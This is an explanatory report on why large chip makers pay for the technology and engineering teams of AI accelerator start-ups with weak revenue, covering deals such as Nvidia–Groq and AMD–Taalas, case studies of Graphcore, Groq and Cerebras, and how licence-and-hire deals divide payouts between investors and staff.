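# Acquihires of AI chip start-ups: why buyers pay for technology and teams when revenue is weak

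## What an acquihire is, and what an AI chip start-up has to sell

An acquihire is a deal in which the buyer mainly wants a company's staff, and often its technology, rather than its sales or customers. In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, agreed to pay about $17 billion to license the chip technology of Groq, a Californian start-up, and hired some of Groq's employees. Nvidia acquired none of Groq's customer contracts, existing products or shares, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The price was roughly 8% of Nvidia's revenue for that financial year.

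The start-up's revenue cannot explain such a price, because Nvidia did not acquire any of it. Nvidia paid for permission to use a set of designs and for people who knew how to develop them further. Other large technology companies have made similar deals since 2024, some with chip designers and some with companies that build AI models. Knowing what the chips do and what a young chip company owns before it has many customers helps explain what these buyers were paying for.

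### The word and its limits

The word "acquihire" began as a joke about Google. On 11 May 2005, Google bought Dodgeball, a two-person company whose service helped people find their friends by text message, for an undisclosed sum, according to InformationWeek's *Google Acquires Mobile Social-Networking Company Dodgeball.com*. The blogger Rex Hammock pointed out that Google was then worth $64.1 billion. In a passage that the investor Feld (2015) quotes, Hammock suggested that buying two people was "more like a 'hire' with a signing bonus". He spelled the word "acqhire" and used it only for small companies with no employees besides their founders. Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, gives his 2005 definition as its earliest citation.

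The term has since broadened, and Feld complained in 2015 that people were calling any acquisition an acquihire. Feld distinguishes four things a buyer may want (product, technology, customers and people) and reserves the word for deals done for people. This definition fits chip companies badly, because chip engineers are worth most to a buyer when they work on designs they already know, and a buyer who hired them without any right to those designs would risk a lawsuit. A workable definition for chip companies therefore has to include technology but still exclude customers and sales.

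In an acquihire, a group of colleagues moves together and the buyer pays their company or its owners, whereas in ordinary hiring an employer makes offers to individuals and their old company and its investors receive nothing. An acquihire also differs from buying a business for its sales, where the buyer values the contracts and revenue and normally wants to keep the products on the market. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* says that an acquihire works like any other acquisition and differs only in its main objective. Many recent deals are instead licence-and-hire deals, which the press often calls reverse acquihires, in which the buyer licenses the start-up's technology and hires key staff without buying the company.

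Whether a deal is an acquihire is a matter of degree, and because the definition depends on what the buyer wants, outsiders usually have to infer the answer. In August 2026 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, agreed to buy Taalas, a Toronto chip start-up. AMD (2026) gave both inference technology and engineering expertise as reasons for the deal. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) suggests that AMD was also paying for Taalas's process for turning an AI model into a chip design in two months, and for a founding team that knew AMD's own technology. None of these reasons is about existing sales. But nobody outside AMD can say how much of the price was for the people and how much for the designs, and the same is true of most chip deals.

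### What the chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the user's input by these weights and adds up the results, billions of times for every word. An ordinary processor handles a few such steps at a time. An AI accelerator is a chip designed to speed up this arithmetic, mostly by doing thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the leading kind. Nvidia first developed them to draw video game images, which also requires a lot of simple arithmetic in parallel.

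The speed at which an AI chip generates text often depends more on how fast it can read memory than on how fast it can do arithmetic. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of it from memory to generate one word, or piece of a word, for a single user. If the memory can deliver 3,200 gigabytes a second, that user gets at most 200 pieces a second, however fast the multipliers are. A chip can serve many users with each reading, though each of them may then wait a little longer. Much of the inventive work on new accelerators goes into this problem. Some designers place more memory on the chip itself, next to the arithmetic units. Taalas has gone further than most by building a model's weights into the transistors, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models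 into silicon* (2026) describes. The drawback is that each chip design serves only one model.

Accelerators do two jobs, training AI models and running them, and the difference affects which start-ups attract buyers. Training builds a model from data. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the model's weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text or images. For a large model, thousands of accelerators share the work for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so the links between chips matter as much as the chips.

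Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to answer requests. Each request is small, but many users send them at all hours and notice delays. Every additional user also adds to the bill. The operator therefore cares about how fast an answer comes and how much it costs in chips and electricity.

Nvidia optimised its Blackwell generation of systems for both training and inference, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). Most of the start-ups discussed as acquihire candidates have chosen inference. Goldman's *After Nvidia’s Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* (2026) describes Groq and its competitor D-Matrix as trading some of the flexibility of Nvidia's processors for greater speed and efficiency in running models. Cerebras, another inference company, makes the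 same trade with a single chip the size of a dinner plate. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, argues that only an architecture other than the GPU can give customers the speed they now want. Feldman is selling such an architecture, as Groq was, but Nvidia's willingness to license a rival design lends his argument some support.

### Who designs, makes and buys them

Most companies that sell accelerators, including Nvidia, AMD and the start-ups, design the chips and pay a contract manufacturer to make them. The most important manufacturer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made Taalas's first test chip.

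Tape-out is the point at which a finished chip design goes to the factory to be made. Before then, the team can correct an error by editing a file. Afterwards, the factory prepares masks, the stencils through which it prints the circuit onto silicon, and the designers wait months for the chips. If the chips have a serious fault, the team may have to pay for new masks and wait again. A design that has never reached tape-out is therefore much riskier than one that has already produced working chips.

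The buyers of AI chips are few and large. AMD (2026) lists the AI developers Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI and the cloud providers Microsoft and Oracle among the companies deploying its newest AI server racks. Nvidia names Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and the specialist cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius as partners already running its latest systems. Some of these customers, including Google, also design their own accelerators. In Nvidia's 2026 financial year, one direct customer accounted for 22% of its revenue and another for 14%. Direct customers include distributors and server builders, so those percentages do not show which companies finally used the chips, but they do show that a newcomer has few potential customers and that much depends on each.

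### What a chip start-up owns

A chip takes years to bring to market, as Matt Murphy, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Goldman. During those years the start-up develops things another chip company could use, even if no one has ordered its chip yet.

| What the start-up has | What it consists of | Can the start-up license it? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit designs | Code describing the chip's logic, and layout files fixing the place of each transistor and wire | Yes, except for parts that belong to outside suppliers |
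| Patents | The right to stop others from using an invention | Yes |
| Compiler software | The program that translates AI models into instructions for the chip | Yes |
| Test results | Measurements of speed, power use and faults, from simulations and from real chips | Yes, as data |
| Factory relationships | Supply contracts, production slots, access to the factory's confidential design rules | Seldom, and only if the factory agrees |
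| An experienced team | People who have taken a chip through tape-out together | No; the buyer has to hire them |

Some licences deliver less than the table might suggest. Patents are public, so a patent licence gives the buyer permission to use an invention but very little new knowledge. Circuit designs are more useful, but they are tied to a particular factory process, and moving one to another can mean redoing much of the layout. They also tend to contain ready-made blocks from other suppliers, such as the circuits that connect the chip to its memory, and the buyer needs its own agreement with each supplier. Factory relationships matter least to a buyer such as Nvidia or AMD, which already places far larger orders with TSMC than any start-up could.

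The compiler matters more than outsiders usually realize, because a fast chip runs slowly if its compiler works badly. A developer writes an AI model in general-purpose software, and the compiler has to break it into steps, decide which part of the chip performs each one, and deliver the right numbers on time. Established companies offer customers extensive finished software along with the hardware. Nvidia, for example, describes its strategy as a platform that combines hardware, systems, software and libraries. A start-up has to write its own compiler, usually while the chip is still changing, and the people who wrote it know which models it handles well and which it doesn't.

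What a team learns from designing a chip stays mostly in its members' heads. Design files record the team's decisions, but seldom the options it tried and abandoned, the simulation results it learned to distrust, or the reason for an odd-looking circuit that is there to avoid a fault. Team members also learn how to work with people in other specialties. Architects decide what the chip should do, logic designers write it out in detail, verification engineers look for errors before manufacture, and physical designers fit everything onto the silicon. After one tape-out, they know whose estimates to trust and where the last design went wrong. A buyer could hire people with the same job titles one at a time and still lack this shared knowledge. Researchers have not settled how much better an existing team performs than equally good individuals hired separately.

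Engineers and licences are worth more together than apart. Engineers who change employers may take their skills with them, but not their old company's files or trade secrets. A licence to use that material lets them carry on with the work they know. A buyer that takes a licence without hiring the engineers gets a large body of material that its own staff would need a long time to understand. When Groq announced its deal with Nvidia, it said that its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff would join Nvidia to help develop the licensed technology. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq may still use the technology and license it to others. In its accounts, Nvidia attributed most of the price to the workforce and the future development of the technology, and much less to the existing technology.

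### From one-person apps to billion-dollar deals

For most of the time the word "acquihire" has been in use, the deals were small and involved software. Google's 2017 agreement with the phone maker HTC was an early, larger hardware deal that gave Google both engineers and a licence. The deals listed below include both full purchases and licence-and-hire arrangements, and in several the buyer plainly wanted the technology as well as the staff.

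- **2010.** Mark Zuckerberg says that Facebook buys companies to get excellent people, at a time when Facebook and Google are both buying small software firms for their staff.
- **2014.** Apple buys SnappyLabs, a camera-app developer with a staff of one, and makes its founder a software engineer. Word Spy quotes the deal as a typical acquihire.
- **2017.** Google agrees to pay HTC $1.1 billion for a group of its phone engineers and a non-exclusive licence.
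- **2023.** AMD announces that it will buy Mipsology, a French AI firm and long-standing partner.
- **2024.** Microsoft makes a licence-and-hire deal with Inflection AI in March, and Amazon makes one with Adept in June. Google does the same with Character.AI. All three start-ups build AI models or services. AMD agrees to buy Silo AI, a team of AI specialists, for $665 million, a deal that ITPro's *AMD’s acquisition spree continues with $665 million deal for Silo AI* places in a longer run of AMD purchases.
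- **December 2025.** Nvidia makes its deal with Groq.
- **October 2026.** Unconventional AI, itself a young chip company, buys the Israeli firm NeuReality, whose founder and 40 employees join the buyer, according to Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel’s NeuReality* (2026).
- **November 2026.** AMD completes its purchase of Taalas for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions, as reported by 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. AMD also completes the $8.2 billion purchase of World Labs, an AI company whose co-founder Fei-Fei Li becomes AMD's chief scientist, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

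## Why AI chip start-ups can have good technology and little revenue

Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras all started in 2016 to build AI accelerators, Graphcore in Bristol and the other two in California. Cerebras had revenue of $24.6 million in 2022, Graphcore had $2.7 million that year, and Groq had $3.4 million in 2023. The Japanese investment firm SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, Nvidia licensed Groq's designs and hired its leaders in 2025, and Cerebras listed its shares in 2026 after a year with $510 million in revenue. All three companies started slowly for similar reasons. A chip company spends heavily for years before it can sell anything, and having a working chip does not guarantee sales.

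### Years of spending before the first sale

Chip start-ups first spend money on engineers and their software for designing and simulating circuits. The consulting firm International Business Strategies estimated that a fairly large chip made with the 2-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in use, costs $725 million to develop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. This includes about $314 million for software and about $154 million for verification, the search for errors before manufacture.

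Start-ups can spend less by choosing older processes. Groq uses a 4-nanometre process at Samsung, and Cerebras uses a 5-nanometre one at TSMC. Even so, Cerebras (2026) reported in the prospectus for its stock listing that it spent $158 million on research and development in 2024 and $243 million in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that a shortage of engineers, tighter schedules and more complex chips have made design a bottleneck.

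Tape-out adds a large fixed cost. SemiAnalysis explains that a leading-edge chip has more than 60 layers that each need their own mask, and the company pays for the whole set however many chips it sells. If design and masks together cost $100 million, that is $10,000 per chip on sales of 10,000 chips and $100 per chip on sales of a million. A start-up with its first product sells too few chips to spread these costs as thinly as Nvidia does.

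The first chips made from a new design usually have faults. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first chips back from the factory needed no redesign. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%. The survey of 604 participants also found that verification took about half of project time and that most projects ran late. Siemens sells verification software, and its survey covers chips of every kind, so 5% is not a success rate for AI start-ups. Engineers can work around some faults in software. But a start-up that budgets for only one attempt takes a large risk, because a second means paying salaries for months more with nothing to sell.

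Chip companies must pay for production before customers pay them. Cerebras has to order wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory prints chips, long before it knows how much it will sell, and wrong guesses have sometimes left it with shortages and sometimes with excess stock. A 2-nanometre wafer reportedly costs $30,000 (TrendForce, *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit*, 2025). At that price, an order for 1,000 would tie up $30 million before the company had bought any servers or cooling units. Cerebras lists advance payments and orders it cannot cancel among its supply risks. It also has no long-term supply commitment from TSMC, which makes chips for much larger rivals.

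Most accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips mounted close to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and start-ups have to compete with Nvidia for it. They seldom disclose how much they pay for it in advance. Cerebras and Groq avoid much of this cost by keeping memory on the processor itself, which has room for far less.

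Customers then want to test the product. A cloud company that might spend hundreds of millions of dollars will first run its own models on a few machines, compare the results with those from its current chips, and see how often the machines fail. Cerebras warns investors that this process takes a long time and may not lead to an order. Cerebras earned its first revenue in 2019, three years after it started, and had an accumulated deficit of $905 million by the end of 2025.

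### Obstacles that remain once the chip works

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors, with a large stock of ready-made routines. AI developers usually write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which uses CUDA routines for the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia chips. A rival has to supply its own version of every routine a customer needs. If the customer's engineers have written their own CUDA code to gain speed, someone has to rewrite and test it, then maintain both versions. Cerebras has a compiler that takes PyTorch programs without CUDA, but the company cautions that developers may still design their models to suit graphics processors. Such models can run poorly on other, equally capable chips.

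This barrier is lower for inference than for training, and lowest when the start-up runs the chips itself. Customers then send text over the internet and get text back, without using the chip's software. Cerebras made its service compatible with the format that OpenAI's customers already use, so developers can switch with little rewriting. But the start-up's engineers still have to make each model run, and the start-up also has to pay for data centres.

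The few customers that could place a very large order often make their own chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud all do, which shrinks an already limited market for specialised chips, according to TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025). Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes carmakers and consumer brands moving into chip design too. A start-up that sells to a large cloud company therefore has to beat both Nvidia's product and the customer's own. This is hard but possible. In March 2026, for example, Amazon signed a term sheet to put Cerebras systems in its data centres.

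Models also change faster than chips. Developers can release a new model within months, while a chip's memory and circuits are fixed once its design goes to manufacturing. Cerebras's current chip holds 44 gigabytes, enough for a model with 8 billion weights, which takes up 16 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least four chips to keep all its weights on them. Cerebras also designed its hardware and software around transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and cannot promise that they will suit later types. Taalas takes the most risk because it builds a single model into each chip design, whereas the owner of a graphics processor can reprogram it for the next model.

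### Graphcore's decline

Graphcore raised more than $700 million from investors including Microsoft and the venture capital firm Sequoia, and a 2020 funding round valued it at $2.8 billion, according to UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023). Microsoft signed a contract for its processors in 2019, but the deal later fell through, according to Techzine. Graphcore's revenue was $10 million in 2019 and lower in the following years, according to XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore*. In 2022, it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost $204.6 million before tax.

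Graphcore cut its staff by 21% to 494 and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea. Data Center Dynamics reported that the company warned it might not survive without new money by May 2024. Sequoia wrote down its stake in 2023, which put off other investors. SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024 for an undisclosed price. insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024) cites press estimates of roughly $600 million, about a fifth of the 2020 valuation and less than investors had put in.

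Graphcore blamed the wider economy and weaker demand for hardware, according to Alliance News. That may explain part of 2022, nearly all of which came before ChatGPT's release. It is less convincing for 2023, when customers were waiting for Nvidia's processors and Graphcore was still short of money. Microsoft's decision to stop using Graphcore's technology, reported by BusinessCloud, is more telling, because Microsoft was an investor and had a reason to want the product to succeed. Outsiders can only guess whether it was unhappy with the chip, the software or the price.

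### Groq's turn to selling access

Groq lost $88.3 million in 2023 on sales of $3.4 million, according to financial documents that Forbes viewed. In March 2024 it had about 4,500 chips in use. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, said there would be 1.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *AI chip startup Groq grabs the spotlight* (2024).

Groq struggled to show people what its chips could do until it put a chatbot on its website in February 2024. A developer's video of the chips producing hundreds of words in less than a second spread widely. Six months later, 300,000 developers were using Groq's cloud service, according to Goldman (2024), in *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips*. Nearly all of them used it for free. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, said the company had limited paid access to just over 30 customers because it lacked capacity. Groq set up a business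 unit, GroqCloud, to sell access to its chips and put Sunny Madra in charge of it.

Selling access let Groq avoid much of the software barrier, but its revenue now depended on how quickly it could install chips in data centres. Groq forecast $100 million in sales for 2024, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Groq Raises $640 Million to Challenge Nvidia’s AI Chip Dominance*, and Sacra, an investment research site, estimates that it reached $90 million. It first projected more than $2 billion for 2025, but by July had cut this to about $500 million.

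Groq attributed the cut to a lack of data-centre capacity, which pushed some revenue into 2026. Industry sources cited by TrendForce pointed to a probable delay in a $1.5 billion agreement with Saudi Arabia, which had begun importing chips from Nvidia and AMD. Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round* reports that Groq's chief operating officer suggested there may have been a misunderstanding. A shortage of space would mean that customers were waiting for Groq, whereas the Saudi purchases would mean that an important customer had alternatives. Groq's cloud business was also losing money in 2025, with over $40 million in revenue and over $64 million in expenses. In mid-2025 the company told investors to expect $1.2 billion in revenue for 2026, and that December it made its deal with Nvidia.

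### Cerebras, the exception

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, and its founders now say the market wasn't ready for them. Its revenue grew from $78.7 million in 2023 to $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $210.8 million, 55% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Like Groq, Cerebras has moved towards selling access. Cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million of that quarter's revenue, while hardware sales fell. The company expects core revenue, which leaves out certain accounting adjustments, of $940 million to $960 million for 2026. It aims to triple its revenue in 2027, according to 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026).

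Very few customers account for Cerebras's sales. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, provided 85% of revenue in 2024. Its share fell to 24% in 2025, but a related customer, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provided another 62%. The next major customer is OpenAI, which has an agreement worth more than $20 billion. That agreement makes up a significant part of the $26 billion in unfilled orders Cerebras had at the end of September 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*.

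Cerebras made large concessions to OpenAI. It gave OpenAI the right to buy 33.4 million shares for almost nothing if certain conditions are met. At the listing price of $185, those shares would be worth about $6.2 billion. The contract also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors. In return, Cerebras got a customer large enough to change its prospects and a $1 billion loan to expand.

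Cerebras withdrew its first attempt to go public in October 2025, amid regulatory scrutiny and concern about its dependence on G42, according to Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip*. It listed on Nasdaq in May 2026 and raised $6.4 billion, the largest initial public offering by a semiconductor company, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*. It has since added Microsoft as a customer, but its order backlog grew by only $1 billion in the third quarter, so Wheatley questions the size of its newer deals. Cerebras still makes an operating loss. In June its finance chief warned that renting data-centre capacity would reduce its cloud margins for the rest of 2026 (Quartz, 2026), although the cloud business's gross margin rose sharply in the third quarter, according to 证券时报.

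### Whether weak revenue just means a weak chip

The simplest explanation for poor sales is that customers tried the chips and preferred Nvidia's. Intel's experience lends this some support. In January 2025 it cancelled Falcon Shores, its planned AI processor for data centres, and its co-chief executive, Michelle Johnston Holthaus, admitted that the company had no meaningful part in the cloud AI market, as Fortune (2025) reported. A lack of money or contacts cannot explain this, because Intel had money, factories and long-standing relationships with the large cloud companies. Either its existing AI chip, Gaudi, was not good enough, or customers relied too heavily on Nvidia's software for even Intel to win them over.

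Cerebras's history suggests that a chip start-up can have good technology despite weak sales. It kept to the same basic idea, a chip made from a whole wafer, through years of weak sales, and its revenue then grew twentyfold between 2022 and 2025 as demand for AI changed a great deal. But Cerebras also released a new chip and its first inference service in 2024, so a better product may explain part of the growth. Two related customers provided 86% of its 2025 revenue, so the sales are only weak evidence that buyers in general prefer its chips.

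The companies' own speed figures don't settle the question, because all three promised large gains and sold very different amounts.

| | Graphcore | Groq | Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed compared with Nvidia's or conventional chips | Up to 16 times, on some tasks | Up to 10 times | Up to 15 times, in inference |
| Annual revenue | $2.7 million (2022) | About $90 million (2024, estimate) | $510 million (2025) |
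| Main known users | Microsoft, until it stopped | Developers, mostly unpaid | Two related customers in Abu Dhabi, then OpenAI |

A more useful test would independently run customers' current models at the same response speed on each chip and compare the full cost of an answer, including electricity and programmers' time. A chip can be very fast for one user and still cost too much when it serves thousands. If a start-up's chip costs more per answer even when its software works well, the chip itself is probably the problem. If it costs less but customers stay with Nvidia because moving their software is too much trouble or the start-up can't deliver enough machines, the problem is access to customers.

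Repeat orders are also informative because a customer that has already moved its software to a new chip has overcome the main barrier, so its next decision depends more on the product itself. Microsoft's decision to stop using Graphcore therefore counts against Graphcore. Cerebras reports that its ten largest customers of 2025 raised their spending by about 80% within a year of their first purchase. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes customers that tried the product and left.

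Groq's evidence is harder to interpret because most of its users were paying nothing, so its long queue doesn't show how many would have paid enough to cover the cost of serving them. The losses of its cloud business suggest that too few did in 2025, though new data centres often lose money until they fill up. A poor product is therefore a plausible explanation for Graphcore's weak sales and an unlikely one for Cerebras's early years, while the question is still open for Groq.

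Nvidia's sales may help show whether Groq's chip design limited Groq's revenue. In March 2026, Nvidia introduced an inference system based on the designs it had licensed from Groq. Nvidia has the software staff, factory capacity and customers that Groq lacked, so if the system sells badly, the design is the most likely reason. Good sales would be harder to interpret, because Nvidia's engineers may have improved the chip.

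## How the deals are built, and who gets paid

Nvidia licensed Groq's designs and hired people who knew them, so it could build a system from those designs without owning Groq. AMD hired the engineers of Untether AI, a Toronto start-up that then closed, in 2025, and bought the whole of Taalas, also in Toronto, in 2026. The form of a deal largely determines who gets the money. Every shareholder has a claim on the price when a buyer purchases a company, but a buyer that hires a team, with or without a licence, can pay much of the money directly to the people it wants.

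### Buying the whole company: AMD and Taalas

In an ordinary purchase, the two companies sign an agreement that fixes the price and conditions, wait for any approvals they need, and exchange money for shares on the closing day. AMD announced its agreement with Taalas on 6 August 2026 and said the deal still needed regulatory approvals. The deal closed 103 days later, on 17 November.

AMD gained control of everything Taalas owned, including its designs, patents and supply contracts. Taalas's debts and legal disputes came with them, because these stay with a company when its shares change hands. The Toronto team was to join AMD's artificial intelligence group under Vamsi Boppana, according to SiliconANGLE. Taalas is no longer an independent company that could license the same technology to Nvidia.

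AMD is paying Taalas's shareholders in cash and AMD shares, 박 reports. Up to $1.4 billion of the $2.9 billion price depends on conditions, so about $1.5 billion is certain. Taalas had raised $219 million in three rounds, $169 million of it in February 2026, according to ServerNews' *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-ускорителей Taalas* (2026). Even the certain part is nearly seven times what the investors put in, so ordinary shareholders, who probably include the three founders, should do well too. All three founders are former AMD employees who went on to lead the chip company Tenstorrent, according to Scott's *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (2026).

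Conditional payments protect a buyer that can't yet tell whether a young technology will work. In chip deals, they commonly depend on technical milestones, such as getting the next chip to work, or on key people staying. Payments tied to people staying work much like retention pay, even when they are part of the price of the shares.

A buyer that wants only part of a company can buy all of it and sell the rest. AMD did this with ZT Systems, a server builder it bought for $4.9 billion. It kept the design and customer support teams and sold the manufacturing unit to Sanmina, an electronics manufacturer, for $3 billion, according to CRN's *AMD Paid $36M On Smaller Acquisitions This Year* (2025). This only works if somebody wants the rest, and a factory business with orders is easier to sell than an unfinished chip and a handful of trial customers.

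### Hiring the team while the company closes: AMD and Untether AI

Untether AI had designed inference chips since 2018 and had products on sale. It had raised $152 million, according to BetaKit's *American chip giant AMD to acquire Untether AI team*, but its last announced funding round was in 2021. It failed to raise more in early 2025, and that June it announced a "strategic agreement" with AMD and said it was closing.

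In this kind of deal, the buyer signs an agreement with the start-up and a separate employment contract with each engineer who accepts an offer. AMD told CRN that it was getting hardware and software engineers to work on compilers, chip design, verification and product integration (*AMD Acquires Team Behind AI Chip Startup Untether AI*). AMD could apply these general skills to its own chips. It did not mention Untether's main invention, which placed memory and processing units side by side to save energy.

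AMD bought none of Untether AI's assets, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Untether's chief executive, Chris Walker, had left in May and was not part of the deal. A person familiar with the deal said Untether might sell its intellectual property separately, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Untether AI exits as chip talent shifts to AMD in acquihire move*, which relays reporting by The Globe and Mail. Untether said it would no longer supply or support its chips or the software for programming them. Its customers included the Indian cloud company Ola-Krutrim, which had already adopted one of its accelerator cards and was developing the next generation with Untether.

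Neither company disclosed the price. The same unnamed person said it was under $100 million, depending on how many employees joined AMD. AMD later reported spending $36 million in 2025 on acquisitions other than ZT Systems. It had announced three such deals by then, for Untether's team and two small companies, Enosemi and Brium. If the $36 million includes the payment to Untether, the start-up received less than a quarter of what its investors had put in.

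The two figures can both be correct. Accountants generally treat engineers' retention pay as wages, so it would not appear in the cost of an acquisition. Or AMD may have recorded the whole deal as hiring. Either way, the investors probably lost most of their money unless the intellectual property sold well.

AMD paid Untether for an agreement that let it make offers to the engineers in an orderly way, before rivals could hire the best of them. It could have approached them one by one without paying the company, because Ontario bans most non-compete clauses and Untether was running out of money, so its engineers would soon have needed jobs. But Meta was also in talks with Untether, and a team is worth more if it moves together. Deals of this kind usually also protect the buyer from a lawsuit over the hiring. Untether is the clearest acquihire among the chip deals, because AMD apparently took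 only people.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

A licence-and-hire deal needs at least two sets of contracts. The start-up grants the buyer a licence, usually non-exclusive, for a fee. Selected employees resign and sign employment contracts with the buyer, often on the same day. According to American Action Forum, the buyer often also pays the start-up to avoid litigation over the hiring. The start-up keeps its shares, its own copy of the technology, its customers and its debts, and continues on a much smaller scale.

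Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 had all of these parts. Microsoft paid a reported $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue. Such a promise is valuable to the buyer because a company that loses its leaders and most of its researchers in one day could accuse the new employer of taking trade secrets or inducing staff to break their contracts. Inflection used the money to pay its investors.

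Other large technology companies soon copied the arrangement, at first with companies that build AI models. The figures below come mostly from press reports, and some combine the licence fee with pay for the people who moved.

| Start-up and buyer | Date | Reported payment | Who moved to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI, Microsoft | March 2024 | $620 million licence, $30 million for a promise not to sue | Two founders and 70 employees |
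| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | About $330 million | Founders and about two-thirds of staff |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion, including pay | Chief executive, a co-founder and others, about 40 in all |
| Enfabrica, Nvidia | September 2025 | Over $900 million in cash and shares | Chief executive and other staff |
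| Poolside, Nvidia | August 2026 | $6 billion licence, plus a $1 billion investment | 109 employees received job offers; the founders stay |

Some sellers got much better prices than others. Adept, which was developing software agents that could operate other programs, said that building its own models would have required much more fundraising. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion, but the reported fee was less than the roughly $414 million it had raised. Google's payment reportedly valued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, at $2.5 billion, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Google had a particular reason to pay, because Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were former Google researchers and Shazeer had helped invent the transformer.

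Nvidia brought the arrangement to the chip industry in September 2025 with Enfabrica, a Californian start-up whose networking chips connect large numbers of AI accelerators. Nvidia hired Enfabrica's chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and licensed the start-up's technology. Its much larger deal with Groq followed that December.

In August 2026 Nvidia used the same structure with Poolside, which had built AI models for writing software. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* gives the terms from a letter Poolside sent to its investors. Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, the system Poolside used to build its models. It also offers jobs to 109 Poolside employees, who are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of models. Nvidia invests a further $1 billion in Poolside at a pre-money valuation (the value agreed before the new money goes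 in) of $12 billion, which gives it about 7.7% of the company.

Like a chip start-up, Poolside needed a lot of money before it could show what it could do. At the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Poolside wrote in its letter that 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough to build a model to rival the best, and that the next year's best models would need a cluster more than ten times larger.

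### How a licence fee reaches investors and staff

Investors in start-ups usually hold preferred shares. When the company is sold, these shares normally let them either get their investment back before anyone else is paid or take their percentage of the price. They take the percentage when the price is high, and everyone with shares gains. But if the price is less than they invested, they take all of it and the employees' shares are worth nothing. If Untether's shares had these usual terms, its engineers got new jobs and whatever AMD offered them to stay, but nothing for their shares or options.

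A licence fee goes to the start-up rather than directly to its shareholders. The board then decides whether to pay a dividend, buy back shares or keep the money for the business. Many American start-ups have charters that require the company to pay shareholders in a fixed order after a sale or an exclusive licence of nearly all its technology. A non-exclusive licence usually falls outside that wording, so the board has more freedom and employees are less certain what they will get.

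The people who move also receive pay from the buyer. Much of it is usually retention pay, which they earn over several years and lose if they leave early. Buyers have good reason to insist on this, because an engineer who has just received millions of dollars for her shares has less need of a job, and the buyer can't stop her from resigning. Some buyers also ask founders to earn part of their proceeds again by staying. Retention pay does not make people productive, and some leave as soon as the last payment arrives.

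Retention pay also changes who benefits from the deal. The buyer chooses who receives it, whereas payment for shares goes to all the owners. In a hypothetical start-up, investors own 60% of the shares, the founders and 50 key engineers own 30%, and 150 other employees own 10%. A buyer willing to spend $1 billion can buy the company, or it can pay a $500 million licence fee and promise $500 million in retention pay to the founders and engineers.

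| Who receives the money | Purchase of all shares | Licence and hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $600 million | $237 million |
| Founders and key engineers | $300 million | $618.5 million, mostly for staying |
| Other employees | $100 million | $39.5 million |
| Corporate tax on the fee | None | $105 million |

The example assumes that the start-up pays the 21% American corporate tax on the whole fee and distributes the rest equally per share. In practice, past losses often reduce the tax. But a start-up that plans to keep operating has to retain some cash, which reduces the payout to shareholders.

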